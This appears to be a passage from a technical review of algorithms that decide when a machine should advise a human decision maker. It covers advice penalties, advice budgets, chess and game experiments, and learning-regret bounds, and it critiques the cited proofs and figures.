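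Some experimental evidence suggests that constant advice is not best for real people. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a system that tries to give advice only when it is likely to help the user. In a large experiment, people made significantly better decisions with this system than with fixed, non-interactive advice, and they responded more positively to the advice they got. If the three conditions above had held and nobody had resisted, advising selectively could not have beaten advising all the time with the same well-chosen advice. But we can't tell from the comparison which assumption failed. The system and its users also interacted in both directions, so the benefit may not have come only from withholding advice.

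### Putting a price on advice

The simplest reason to defer is a penalty on advice. Chen and colleagues subtract a constant β from the machine's reward each time it advises. The machine then advises when the gain exceeds β, provided that the action values in the formula also include the penalties for any later advice.

These later costs can make early advice more attractive. With β = 0.2, a worse patient on day 2 is worth 2.8 to the machine instead of 3, because it will pay to advise the drip. Patients who get the drip on day 1 are less likely to reach that state, so advising it on day 1 now gains 0.33, up from 0.30. As β rises, the machine's policy for the two days changes like this:

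| Advice cost β | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Advises the drip for a borderline patient on day 1 and for a worse patient on day 2 |
| From about 0.35 to 1 | Defers on day 1 and advises the drip for a worse patient on day 2 |
| Above 1 | Always defers |

It defers on stable patients at any positive β, since the clinician already gives them the best treatment.

*Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar device. A lazy-MDP is an ordinary MDP with an extra "lazy" action that leaves the step to a default policy. Every other action incurs a penalty η. The agent controls the system directly, so nobody can refuse its choices, and ψ is 1 in this report's notation.

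Jacq and colleagues define the *lazy-gap* of a state as the value of the best action minus the expected value of the default policy's choice. They prove that the best policy takes control exactly when the lazy-gap exceeds η, again with future penalties included in the values. The lazy-gap is the same quantity that the mixture model multiplies by ψ, so for an adviser the condition becomes

ψ · lazy-gap > β, or equivalently lazy-gap > β / ψ

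If a clinician accepts one suggestion in five, the system should advise her only when her default action falls short of the suggested one by more than five times the penalty for giving advice.

According to Jacq and colleagues, the agent stops acting altogether when the penalty reaches the largest lazy-gap in any state, calculated with the default policy in charge for the rest of the task. In the two-day example, this limit on β is 1, the gain from advising the drip for a worse patient on day 2. A designer can calculate the limit from the default policy and ψ before solving for any advice policy, and use it to choose a sensible range of penalties to try.

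In one test, an agent has to cross three rivers by slippery bridges. The default policy acts perfectly on land and randomly on the bridges, and the penalty for falling in is 100 times the reward for reaching the goal. The lazy-gap was positive only on the bridges, so the agent took control only there. The researchers had put the default policy's mistakes there, so the result confirms the formula but gives little evidence of how easily the method finds mistakes in a real default policy.

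They also tried Atari games with a default policy that pressed buttons at random. In *Private Eye*, an agent that took control about 20% of the time scored higher than a standard agent that always chose its own actions. In *Zaxxon*, an agent that took control less than 30% of the time reached 80% of the standard agent's score. The scores are averages over only three runs, and no human took part, but they suggest that in some tasks most of the value depends on a small share of the steps.

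A flat β applies the same penalty to a suggestion that confirms the clinician's plan as to one that contradicts it, though the two may not be equally annoying. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) proposes a method that accounts for a person's tolerance for reconciling contradictory recommendations, her past decisions, and how she uses her discretion. Treating confirming and contradictory advice differently can change the machine's choice. Suppose advice carries a penalty of 0.1 only when it contradicts what the person was about to do. For the expert in the table of four people, that happens 10% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.01, less than the gain of 0.03, and the machine now advises. For the person who is often wrong and rarely listens, it happens 70% of the time, so the expected penalty is 0.07 and the machine still defers.

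When a decision has no effect on later ones, it is enough to weigh the gain against the cost. Montreuil and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for a setting where "advice" means extra information for whoever makes a prediction. For a given expert, the information is better than none exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. The comparison is easier to get wrong over several steps.

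### What Proposition 1 can and cannot decide

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns the states in which the best policy under the penalty β gives advice. In any such state, giving that advice and then using the best unpenalised advice policy beats deferring to the end of the task by at least β. In symbols, if π*_β is the best penalised policy and π*_β(s) is not "defer", then

Q*(s, π*_β(s)) − V^{π_H}(s) ≥ β

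where Q* and V leave out the advice cost and both depend on the step.

The proof compares advising now with deferring for the rest of the task, which incurs no penalty. If advising is the better choice, its penalised value, which subtracts β for this step, must be at least the value of deferring throughout. Moving β to the other side and dropping any penalties for later advice, which cannot reduce the left-hand side, gives the inequality.

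So the machine should defer whenever the difference is smaller than β, but a larger difference does not always mean it should advise. For the borderline patient with β = 0.5, advising the drip on day 1 and continuing with the best advice is worth 12.0, and deferring on both days is worth 11.3. The difference of 0.7 exceeds β, yet the best penalised policy defers on day 1.

The reason is that the machine can defer on day 1 and still advise on day 2. Only 0.3 of the 0.7 comes from advising on day 1, and the other 0.4 comes from advising on day 2. In an extreme case, a clinician might choose perfectly on day 1 and badly on day 2. The inequality could then hold by a wide margin on day 1, even though advice that day would add nothing.

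To decide whether to advise now, the machine has to compare advising with deferring *once*, assuming that it follows the same penalised policy afterwards in both cases. Both the gain formula and the rule for lazy-MDPs use this comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest solving the penalised problem for different values of β to rank states by how critical advice is. That ranking avoids the difficulty because it uses the solved policies and not just the inequality. They also show that β is closely related to a limit on how many times the machine may advise.

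### Does more adherence always help?

According to Proposition 2 in the same paper, if one set of θ values is at least as high as another for every state and every piece of advice, then the best achievable value is at least as high too. One of Chen and colleagues' learning algorithms depends on this result, which is false as stated for people who resist advice.

Suppose the human has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and chooses each half the time. Advising the good action has no effect on her, so its θ is 0.5. If the machine advises the bad action, she never takes it, so its θ is 0. The machine can therefore ensure that she takes the good action by always advising the bad one. The formula also gives a gain of (0 − 0.5) · (0 − 1) = 0.5, which is positive because both factors are negative.

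If her θ for the bad action rises from 0 to 0.5 and her other θ stays the same, advice no longer has any effect on her. The best value the machine can achieve falls by half, to 0.5, even though her adherence has gone up.

The proof in the paper's appendix excludes this case because Chen and colleagues assume there that θ is never lower than the default probability of the advised action. The proposition itself does not state this condition. Under that assumption, a machine advising a more receptive person can reproduce the behaviour of a less receptive one by staying silent some of the time. Suppose someone chooses the best action 30% of the time by default and 80% of the time when advised. If the machine advises her at random one time in five, she takes the action 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 40% of the time, just like the person in the table who rarely listens. The machine can therefore do at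 least as well with her as with the less receptive person.

Mixing advice and silence can only produce probabilities between the more receptive person's default and her θ. If the less receptive person's θ is below the default, as it was for the bad action, the machine cannot imitate the less receptive person and the proof fails. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove the corresponding result for the mixture model with a similar argument. They need no extra condition because their model already rules out resistance.

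Resistance is therefore a less straightforward reason to defer than the last row of the table of four people suggests. Advising that person to take the best action gives a worse result than deferring, but if she also resists bad advice, recommending a worse action might give a better one. Few hospitals would accept a program that deliberately recommends the wrong treatment. This tactic also depends on a precise estimate of how she reacts, and if she starts to follow the program's advice, the patient gets the wrong treatment. A designer can prevent this by letting the machine advise only actions that are worth more than the person's default choice. If she resists all of those, the machine should defer.

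## Choosing the few moments to advise

Few people could say what penalty β an unwanted suggestion deserves, because β is in units of reward. Chen and colleagues propose that the human set a limit instead, such as advice no more than D times in H steps. With this *advice budget*, the machine looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

expected number of suggestions ≤ D

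An MDP with a limit of this kind is a *constrained MDP*.

### The price of a suggestion

As an invented example, suppose a patient stays for five mornings and a suggestion adds a fixed amount on each morning, regardless of what happens on the others.

| Morning | Gain from advising |
|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 |
| Tuesday | 0.1 |
| Wednesday | 0.5 |
| Thursday | 0.3 |
| Friday | 0.7 |

With a budget of two suggestions, the program should advise on Monday and Friday, for a total gain of 1.6. It would do the same with no budget and a penalty β between 0.5 and 0.7 for each suggestion. A third suggestion would add 0.5, and giving up Friday's would lose 0.7, so β measures the value of one suggestion more or less at this budget. If the budget rises to three, β falls to between 0.3 and 0.5.

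Chen and colleagues derive this link from duality, a standard result in optimisation. Suppose the program loses β for each suggestion, chooses its best policy under that penalty, and then gets β · D back. A policy that keeps to the budget loses at most β · D in penalties, so its adjusted total, after β · D is returned, is at least as high as its total without penalties. The program's adjusted total is therefore never lower than the best total within the budget, and at the right β the two are equal. In the five-morning example, the adjusted gain is 1.7 at β = 0.4 and β = 0.8, but 1.6 at β = 0.6.

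In this version of the two-day patient example from the earlier sections, the number of suggestions depends on how the case develops. The clinician again accepts advice half the time.

| Plan | Expected suggestions | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Never advise | 0 | 11.3 |
| Advise only if the patient is worse on day 2 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| Advise only on day 1 | 1 | 11.75 |
| Advise on day 1, and on day 2 if the patient is worse | 1.25 | 12.0 |

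Going from no advice to advice for worse patients adds 0.4 for 0.4 suggestions, or 1 per suggestion. Also advising on day 1 adds another 0.3 for 0.85 more suggestions, or about 0.35 per suggestion. These rates are the two values of β at which the machine's policy changed in the previous section.

With a budget of one suggestion per patient, the best policy chooses between two plans at random. The program follows the fullest plan for 12 in 17 patients and advises the rest only if they get worse. This averages one suggestion per patient and gives a total of 11.91, better than the 11.75 from always making the suggestion on day 1.

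But some clinicians will then get two suggestions about the same patient, which may not be what they meant by a limit of one. If the limit is strict, the program has to include the number of suggestions it has left in the state, and the best it can achieve here is 11.75.

### When one intervention changes the value of another

Ranking the five mornings by gain works only because the gains are independent. If Monday's suggestion prevented the complication that makes Friday's suggestion useful, Monday and Friday would still have the two largest gains in the table. But together they would add only 0.9, while Monday and Wednesday would add 1.4.

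The two-day example has a milder version of this overlap. For simplicity, these figures assume the program overrides the clinician. If every borderline patient gets the drip on day 1 and she handles day 2 alone, the total rises by 0.9 from the default of 11.3. If she handles day 1 alone and every worse patient gets the drip on day 2, it rises by 0.8. Doing both raises it by 1.1, less than the combined 1.7, because few patients get worse after the drip.

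Two interventions can also be more valuable together than separately. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example of the familiar and the new route, starting the doctor on the new route leaves her worse off if she then takes the wrong step, and telling her the right step is useless if she never starts on that route. Only the combination improves on her default, so ranking interventions by their separate gains would miss it.

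The constrained MDP avoids both errors by comparing whole policies, but it requires a model of what follows from every state. A task like chess has far too many states to work through.

### If the machine may intervene only once

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, the chess study by Narayanan, Panjwani, Sen and Ho, begins with the case of a single intervention. After it, the human is certain to play on alone, so the value of taking action a in state s is the action value under her own default policy. The gain from overriding her is

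Δ(s, a) = Q^{π_H}(s, a) − V^{π_H}(s)

The best override in a state is the action with the highest Q^{π_H}, and the best moment to advise is the state where that action's gain is largest. In chess, the objectively strongest move may depend on a precise follow-up that a weak player will miss, so a plainer move might win her more games.

To pick the largest gain, the program would have to know in advance which states the task will pass through. During play it sees only the present state, and it must either intervene now or save the intervention for a better moment that may never come. This is an *optimal stopping* problem. Let W(s) be the value of holding an unused intervention in state s. Then

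W(s) = max( best Δ in s, E[W(s′)] )

where s′ is the next state if the human acts by default. The program should intervene when the gain now is larger than the expected value of waiting.

For the borderline patient, overriding on day 1 gains 0.9. If the program waits, there is a 40% chance of a worse patient on day 2, for whom overriding would gain 2, so waiting is worth 0.8 on average. The program should therefore intervene on day 1, even though the gain on day 2 could be more than twice as large.

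For an adviser, each gain is again multiplied by ψ, so the ranking of moments and moves changes only if ψ differs between them.

### What changes with several interventions

When the machine may intervene again later, the correct action values are those of the assisted policy, which depends on later interventions the program is still choosing. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by using Q^{π_H}, the action values for the human playing on alone. They also weight states by how often the human reaches them without help. Both approximations are good when interventions are rare and get worse as interventions become more common.

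In the two-day example, the day 1 override adds only 0.3 if the program will also override on day 2, but its value under Q^{π_H} is still 0.9.

The chess budget is a share B of the player's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues use a number of suggestions D. To meet the chess budget, the program intervenes whenever the estimated gain passes a threshold, which serves the same purpose as β. A higher threshold produces fewer interventions.

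### Simulated chess

To estimate Q^{π_H}, Narayanan and colleagues needed a model of how people play. They further trained a neural network from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero to imitate humans, using 256 million positions from fast online games on Lichess. The players' ratings, which measure strength, were spread evenly between 400 and 2800. The network takes the rating as an input, so one model can imitate players of any strength. Given a position, it predicts the probability of each move and the expected result if people of that rating play on, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5.

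They compared three choices of move in 500,000 positions, 100,000 at each of five ratings from 800 to 2400:

- the move the human actually played
- the move preferred by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, which assumes perfect play afterwards
- the move with the highest predicted result under human play, which they call Valuemax

After each move, the imitation model played both sides of the game to the end 64 times. Valuemax won more often than either alternative at every rating (p < 0.001). Its lead over Stockfish's move was more than 2% for players rated 800 and about 0.3% for players rated 2400. The lead should shrink as ratings rise, since stronger players can better follow up an engine's move.

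This comparison favours Valuemax, because the same model that picked its moves also played out the games. It shows how much a player would gain if she played like the model, but doesn't test whether real players do.

The team simulated 2,560 full games with repeated interventions for each combination of strategy, threshold and rating. Valuemax beat Stockfish when the machine made few of the moves and lost to it when the machine made many. For 800-rated players, Valuemax stayed ahead until the machine was making about half of their moves, but for 2400-rated players, only up to about 5%. As the machine intervenes more often, it also makes more of the follow-up moves, and the assumption that a human will play them stops being true.

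The researchers also looked at which positions triggered interventions when the machine stepped in on about 5% of moves. For 800-rated players, positions where the opponent's king was badly exposed were about 19 percentage points more common among interventions than among other positions. For 2400-rated players, this difference was no longer among the ten largest. One explanation they offer is that weak players reach a winning attack and then fail to finish it, while strong players need no help there. The analysis is only descriptive, but it suggests that the best moments to help can differ greatly between people doing the same task.

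### Twenty players and 600 games

For the test with real players, the team recruited 20 people through local chess clubs. Their standardised ratings ranged from 800 to 2400. Each played 30 games, ten for each of the three choices of move. Each game began from a set position with the chosen move already played. The participant then played on against the imitation model, with three minutes on the clock and two extra seconds per move.

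In typical positions, the expected difference between Valuemax and Stockfish was so small that detecting it could have taken tens of thousands of games. So the researchers used only positions where their simulations predicted that Valuemax would beat both Stockfish's move and the model's typical human play by at least 20%.

For players rated below 2000, Valuemax did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001). Among the weakest players, the differences exceeded 35%. In the highest band, the team found no difference between Valuemax and Stockfish, although the imitation model had predicted a difference of more than 20%. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong players would handle the engine's positions and overestimated how well weak players would.

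The sample was small, with seven players in the highest band and about 70 games there for each choice of move. If the games were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two win rates would be roughly 17 percentage points. The 35% difference exceeds that margin, but a 10-point advantage among the strong players could easily have gone undetected. Because the positions were selected, none of these differences describes an ordinary game.

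The machine's move was already on the board, so players could not refuse it and ψ was 1 by design. The study therefore tests which move helps a player most once she has accepted it, but not whether she would accept it. It also does not test whether the program can pick the right moments to advise, because the researchers fixed the positions beforehand.

### One tip for the whole task

Some advisers can give advice only before the task begins. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, designed an algorithm that chooses a single *tip*, a rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The algorithm uses records of people working without advice and Q*, the value of taking an action and then following the best policy. For each candidate tip, it goes through the records, replaces the human's action with the tip's wherever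 the tip applies, and adds up Q* over all the steps. It then chooses the tip with the highest total.

The method looks for the tip that closes most of the gap between human and optimal play. It gives weight to differences that hurt performance and ignores those that are frequent but harmless. It assumes that people will visit much the same states after getting the tip as before.

Narayanan and colleagues object that this approach does not allow for the human's mistakes after the intervention. They are right, though the problem comes less from Q* itself than from the assumption about states. Losses measured with Q* add up to the whole gap, as the clinician's potentials did, as long as the sum runs over the states that people actually visit. If the algorithm used the states people visit *after* the tip, the sum would include all their later mistakes. Because it uses the states they visited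 before the tip, it misses any change in how often they reach the states where they make mistakes.

The two-day example shows the effect. Take two possible tips for the clinician, and suppose she follows either one exactly:

| Tip | Gain according to the algorithm | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Give borderline patients the drip | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Give worse patients the drip | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The algorithm would choose the tip about worse patients because it misses most of the benefit of treating borderline patients well, which is that fewer of them get worse. The resulting loss is only 0.1 here, and Bastani and colleagues report that the visited states did not shift much in their own data. The algorithm can also overestimate a tip's benefit if the tip leads people into situations they handle badly. The journal version, *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025),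 acknowledges that following a tip can hurt a worker who does not adjust her later decisions.

### Four kinds of advice in a virtual kitchen

Bastani and colleagues tested the tips in a computer game about a burger kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds, and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Leaving a worker idle can be better than giving them a job they do slowly. The fewest steps possible is 20 with all three workers and 34 without the chef.

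The researchers collected records from 355 people who played without tips, and then randomly assigned 2,328 new players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to one of four conditions:

- no tip
- the algorithm's tip
- the tip that experienced players most often recommended
- a tip based on how often the optimal policy takes each action, regardless of how much the action matters

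Of the new players, 1,317 played three rounds with the full kitchen. Those given the algorithm's tip, that the chef should never plate, took 22.5 steps on average in the last round, significantly fewer than players in any other condition (p ≤ 0.0002). Of those given the tip, 35% played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other conditions.

The other 1,011 played two rounds with the full kitchen and then four without the chef. In this version, the algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice. Players who saw it took 37.1 steps in the last round, again significantly fewer than those given the tip from experienced players (p = 0.006) and those in the remaining groups (p < 0.0001). Nineteen per cent of them played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group. Players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with the algorithm's tip reached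 in their first round without the chef.

Players given the frequency-based tip did worse than players given no tip. The bottleneck was cooking, but the tip was to have the sous-chef plate twice. Plating happens near the end of the game, when players can save little time.

The experienced players had noticed the bottleneck, but recommended that the server cook only once. More people followed their tip than the algorithm's, perhaps because the server is slow at cooking and everyone had just learned not to let him do it. The algorithm's tip still produced better results. The algorithm does not account for how many people will follow a tip, because Bastani and colleagues considered that too hard to predict in advance.

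The experiment is good evidence that advice should target the most harmful mistakes rather than the most common ones. It does not show whether Q* or Q^{π_H} better measures that harm, because no group received a tip chosen with Q^{π_H}.

### Finding the steps where advice fails

These losses add up to the whole gap, a rule called the *shortfall decomposition*. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri extend it to people who sometimes refuse advice, summing the losses over the states that the assisted human visits.

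When the program advises the clinician on both days and she accepts half the time, a borderline patient gets tablets 37.5% of the time. Each time loses 0.4, so the average loss is 0.15. A quarter of patients are worse on day 2, and each of them loses 1 on average. The total loss is 0.15 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.4, the difference between 12.4 and 12.0.

To measure how well advice works in a given state, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri define its *efficiency*:

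efficiency = 1 − (potential with advice) / (potential without advice)

An efficiency of 1 means that the advice removes all of the loss in that state, and 0 means that it removes none. For a worse patient, advice reduces the potential from 2 to 1, so the efficiency is 0.5. It is also 0.5 for a borderline patient, because in the mixture model the efficiency of recommending the best action always equals ψ. But advice closes 64% of the total gap, reducing it from 1.1 to 0.4, because it also keeps patients out of the state where the clinician does worst.

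McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call a state with high potential and low efficiency a *pitfall*, and propose that designers concentrate on pitfalls. Like the tip algorithm, potential measures only the loss at that step. On that measure, a worse patient (2) looks far more important than a borderline one (0.3), although a single override does slightly more good on day 1. They also suggest changing the advice at earlier steps to keep people away from pitfalls, but designers can't identify which earlier steps matter from potential alone.

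Their formula for the best recommendation has a related fault. It scores each recommendation as if the human will follow the best policy from the next step on, but the human may refuse the next piece of advice too. For the doctor with two routes, the formula favours the new one even when she accepts advice only half the time.

### What the charging game showed

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri applied these measures to the electric-car game, using data from two experiments by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri with 490 participants and 3,430 runs. Each person played seven rounds and received advice in rounds 3 to 5.

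Most of the loss without advice came from the early and middle decisions. Advice that everyone followed could save 58 minutes at the start with an empty battery and 41 minutes at exit 2 with 15% charge, but only 7 minutes near the destination, where almost any feasible choice was nearly optimal.

Precise advice, which named an exact amount of charge, had an efficiency of 0.85 to 0.95 in every state while players were receiving it. Broad advice, which named only a strategy, reached 0.45 to 0.65. The median loss per round was 18 minutes with precise advice and 67 with broad advice.

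The order reversed once the advice stopped. The efficiency of precise advice fell to between 0.25 and 0.40, while that of broad advice was still between 0.55 and 0.70. In the last round, with new traffic conditions, players lost a median of 142 minutes if they had received precise advice and 89 if they had received broad advice. The pitfalls after precise advice were at exits 2 and 3, where players had to work out a new charge for themselves.

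Several of the manuscript's figures do not fit together:

- The potential of 41 minutes at exit 2 is larger than the 23 minutes that separate the best and worst actions in the same state, which is impossible.
- The average gap during the advice rounds appears as 223 minutes for precise advice, the same as with no advice, and 267 for broad advice. By the decomposition, these should equal the average losses. With a median loss of 18 minutes, the worse half of the precise-advice runs would have to lose at least 428 minutes each on average, and running out of charge costs only 300.
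- The 53-minute difference in the last round appears as 37% of total game time. It is about 37% of the 142 minutes lost, and under 5% of the optimal time on the short route.

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also derive an upper limit on what a designer loses by advising instead of controlling the car directly. For precise advice, this limit is 256 minutes, which is too high to be useful because a program that never advised would lose only 223 minutes.

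The pattern of large losses early and small ones near the destination is plausible given how the game works, but the exact potentials and efficiencies need checking before anyone uses them to set a budget. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri use these estimates to propose precise advice at the start and at exit 2 on familiar routes, broad advice at exit 2 when conditions change, and no advice near the destination. They have not tested this schedule on new players.

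## Learning the rule from interaction

A newly installed program may lack data on the clinician's default policy, her adherence, or how patients respond to each treatment. It can learn the default policy and the patients' responses by observing her work, but it can't learn her adherence until it gives advice that she can accept or refuse.

A program that learns by trying out advice loses reward when it tries the worse option. In the earlier example, the clinician accepts a drastic treatment 20% of the time and a milder one 80% of the time, and advising the milder one gained 0.28 more reward. A program that has yet to discover this loses 0.28 each time it advises the drastic one. The total reward lost while learning, compared with using the best rule from the start, is called *regret*.

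Chen and colleagues give algorithms for two situations. In the first, the program is given the task and the default policy but not the adherence level θ. In the second, it is given none of the three.

### Assume she will accept, then correct

The first algorithm is UCB-AD, short for "upper confidence bound" and "adherence". It works like this:

1. Set θ to 1 for every state and every piece of advice.
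2. Compute the best advice policy as if these values were true.
3. Use that policy for one *episode*, a single run of the task from start to finish, such as one patient's stay.
4. For each state and piece of advice, divide the number of times she took the advised action by the number of times the program advised it.
5. Add a margin for chance error, which shrinks as suggestions accumulate, and cap the result at 1. Then return to step 2.

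Starting with an estimate of θ that is too high is safer than starting too low, because the program will give the advice, record the refusals and lower its estimate. If the estimate starts too low, the program may never give the advice and so never get the data to correct the estimate. The method relies on Proposition 2, that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable value, so the guarantee can fail for someone who resists advice.

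Suppose the program advises on 1,000 patients who each need one decision, and the clinician never chooses the drastic or the milder treatment by default. With the margin from the paper's proof and a 10% allowed chance of failure, the program would advise the drastic treatment for about 90 of them, for a total loss of about 25. A narrower margin would reduce this loss, but an unlucky run of refusals could make the program permanently stop giving good advice.

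### Explore first, set the penalty later

The second algorithm, RFE-β, has two stages. The first is *reward-free exploration*, in which the program gathers data without trying to earn reward. For each step h, state s and piece of advice a, it keeps a measure of uncertainty:

W_h(s, a) = min( H, 16H² · φ / n + (1 + 1/H) · Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · max W_{h+1}(s′, a′) )

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of times the program has given this advice at this step and state, φ grows slowly with n, and p̂ is the estimated chance of each next state. The first term is the uncertainty about this advice, and the second is the uncertainty about later steps. In each episode the program gives the advice with the highest W, then updates its counts. It stops when the uncertainty at the start of the task falls below a set threshold.

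In the second stage, the algorithm uses the estimated model to compute the best advice policy for any advice cost β. It needs no new data when β changes, because β affects only the reward and the exploration did not depend on the reward. It can also use the same model to compute a policy for every advice budget D. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each of these policies comes within 2ε of the best total reward for its budget and exceeds the budget by at most ε suggestions on average, where ε is the error the designer allows.

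As printed, the exploration stage chooses only among pieces of advice and never defers. It would also have to defer in some episodes, because the program estimates the effect of deferring from episodes in which it deferred.

On a ward, exploration would be hard to justify. The program would recommend tablets for sicker patients because it had little data on such cases, and it would keep doing so after bad early results until its uncertainty was low enough. UCB-AD recommends a treatment only if, given the data so far, that treatment could still be part of the best policy.

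### How many patients the guarantees allow

The guarantees depend on five quantities:

- H, the number of steps in an episode
- S, the number of states
- A, the number of actions the human can take
- ε, the shortfall in total reward that the designer will tolerate, with each step's reward between 0 and 1
- δ, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails

UCB-AD uses a policy more than ε below the best in at most on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes. RFE-β ends its exploration stage after on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes. Both expressions omit constants and logarithms, including the effect of δ.

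Chen and colleagues compare UCB-AD with two general-purpose learners that don't use the structure of advice, one by Dann and Brunskill (2015) and one by Jin and colleagues (2018). To illustrate the bounds, suppose patients stay five days, their condition is one of 20 states, there are three treatments, and the hospital will tolerate a shortfall of 0.5 out of a possible 5.

| Learner | Order of the bound | Patients in this example |
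|---|---|---|
| UCB-AD | H²S²A/ε² | 120,000 |
| Dann and Brunskill | H³S²A/ε² | 600,000 |
| Jin and colleagues | H⁴SA/ε² | 150,000 |
| RFE-β | H⁵SA/ε² | 750,000 |

If a clinician treats 500 such patients a year, UCB-AD could give her substandard advice for 240 years without breaking its guarantee. The omitted factors make that period even longer, and in the proof for RFE-AD, a version of RFE-β without the advice penalty, they come to more than a billion. These are worst-case limits, and learning may be far quicker in practice, but the guarantees give a hospital no useful assurance.

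UCB-AD improves on Dann and Brunskill's method by a factor of H because θ is the same at every step. Given the task and the default policy, θ is the only unknown in the program's predictions, so a refusal at one step also improves its predictions for later steps. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the general-purpose learners also have to learn the task.

UCB-AD's bound is higher than Jin and colleagues' bound whenever S is greater than H², which here means more than 25 states. The appendix has a finer version of UCB-AD's bound that replaces one factor of S with the largest number of states a single suggestion can lead to, which lowers the bound if that number is small.

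The bound for RFE-β is also worse than H⁵SA/ε² suggests, because the full theorem multiplies this term by a bracket that contains S. The appendix writes the bound as H⁵S²A/ε², which raises the example from 750,000 patients to 15 million. Two of the five factors of H appear because β can be as large as H, so the penalised rewards cover a range H times wider and the estimates have to be H times more precise.

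### A simulated bird with two kinds of player

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on a version of the game *Flappy Bird*. The bird crosses a grid of 7 by 20 cells, which gives 140 states. Each move takes it forward one cell and either up one, up two or down one. A star earns a reward of 1, and hitting a wall or the edge ends the game. The first part of the map has many stars and almost no walls, the second has many walls and few stars, and the third has both.

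The experiment used two programmed players instead of people. Greedy goes for stars in the next column, and Safe avoids walls in the next column. Both follow advice with probability 0.9, except advice to go up two cells, which they follow with probability 0.7.

With both players, UCB-AD had lower regret than RFE-AD and the strong general-purpose learner EULER. Part of this advantage comes from UCB-AD being given the map and the player's default policy. EULER was given the rewards but not how the players moved. It also got 300,000 extra games of exploration that did not count towards its regret.

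The version of UCB-AD in the test also used a smaller, hand-tuned margin. After 100 suggestions, this margin adds at most about 0.12 to the estimated adherence, while the margin in the proof would still leave the estimate at 1. The test therefore shows that a tuned version works well, but provides little evidence of how the version with the guarantee would perform.

The researchers ran UCB-AD for 800,000 games with Greedy and 200,000 with Safe. A person playing eight hours a day at 20 seconds a game would need about a year and a half to finish 800,000 games, and their play would surely change in that time.

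In another comparison, UCB-AD had lower regret when adherence was 0.8 throughout than when it was 0.4. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the player relying less on a poor default policy. But they measure regret against the best policy for the same player, who relies on that default just as much. The difference could also arise because UCB-AD starts by assuming that θ is 1, which needs less correction if the true value is 0.8.

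With β = 0.3, RFE-β learned to advise in different places for each player:

| Part of the map | Greedy | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Many stars, few walls | Mostly defers | Advises |
| Many walls, few stars | Advises | Mostly defers |
| Both | Advises | Advises |

This pattern makes sense because Greedy needs no help collecting stars and Safe needs little help avoiding walls. The pattern comes from one typical game per player, and the researchers designed the players with these weaknesses.

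Another experiment tested advice budgets on a simpler map, where Greedy needs at least two suggestions to get past a wall to two stars. Without those suggestions, it takes a nearby star and crashes. With a budget of one suggestion, the method based on RFE-β learned slightly faster than UC-CFH, an existing learner for constrained MDPs. The data from those 1,500 games then gave near-optimal policies for budgets of two to five, whereas UC-CFH would have needed a new run for each budget. Being able to reuse the data is the strongest argument for RFE-β when a designer doesn't yet know how much advice people will tolerate.

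### A driving test with little to learn

The appendix adds a driving test in a simulator adapted from work on switching control between a machine and a driver. A car moves along a three-lane road for ten steps. Each cell of the road is empty with probability 0.4, or contains a stone or another car with probability 0.3 each. An empty cell earns 1, a stone earns 0.5, and hitting a car or leaving the road ends the run.

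The simulated driver avoids cars in the next row but ignores stones and cannot see beyond that row. The program sees the next two rows, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 states. The driver follows advice to go straight with probability 0.9 and advice to change lanes with probability 0.7.

In 400,000 training runs, UCB-AD again did better than RFE-AD and reached a near-optimal policy very early. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because the policy based on optimistic adherence happened to be the best one. If so, UCB-AD could have always assumed full adherence and done just as well, so the result is weak evidence that UCB-AD can learn a driver's adherence.

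### Q-learning with one adherence estimate

*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) handles an unknown task with *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of action values instead of building a model of the task. After each step, Q-learning moves one entry in the table towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow. Faros and colleagues replace this assumption with the mixture model and its acceptance probability ψ. Ignoring the discount on future rewards, their target for the entry is

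r + ψ · (highest Q in the next state) + (1 − ψ) · (Q of the default action there)

Suppose the patient is sicker in the next state, where the drip is worth 4 and tablets are worth 0. If the clinician gives tablets by default and accepts advice half the time, the next state counts as 2 instead of 4.

The algorithm estimates ψ as the share of suggestions the human has followed so far. It uses one number for all states and assumes that the designer knows the default policy, which must always choose the same action in a given state. Even then, the estimate is too high if the algorithm counts advice that matches the default as accepted. If half of all suggestions match the default and the true ψ is 0.4, the estimate is 0.7.

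Faros and colleagues prove that the action values converge to the correct ones, but the update in their proof differs slightly from the one in their algorithm. The standard argument for Q-learning probably covers the algorithm too, as long as every action keeps occurring in every state, which a human who refuses advice can prevent. Exploration in this setting usually means taking a random action some of the time, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* points out that this produces the same kind of mixed policy as partial adherence. However, a designer can adjust the rate of exploration but not how often the human refuses.

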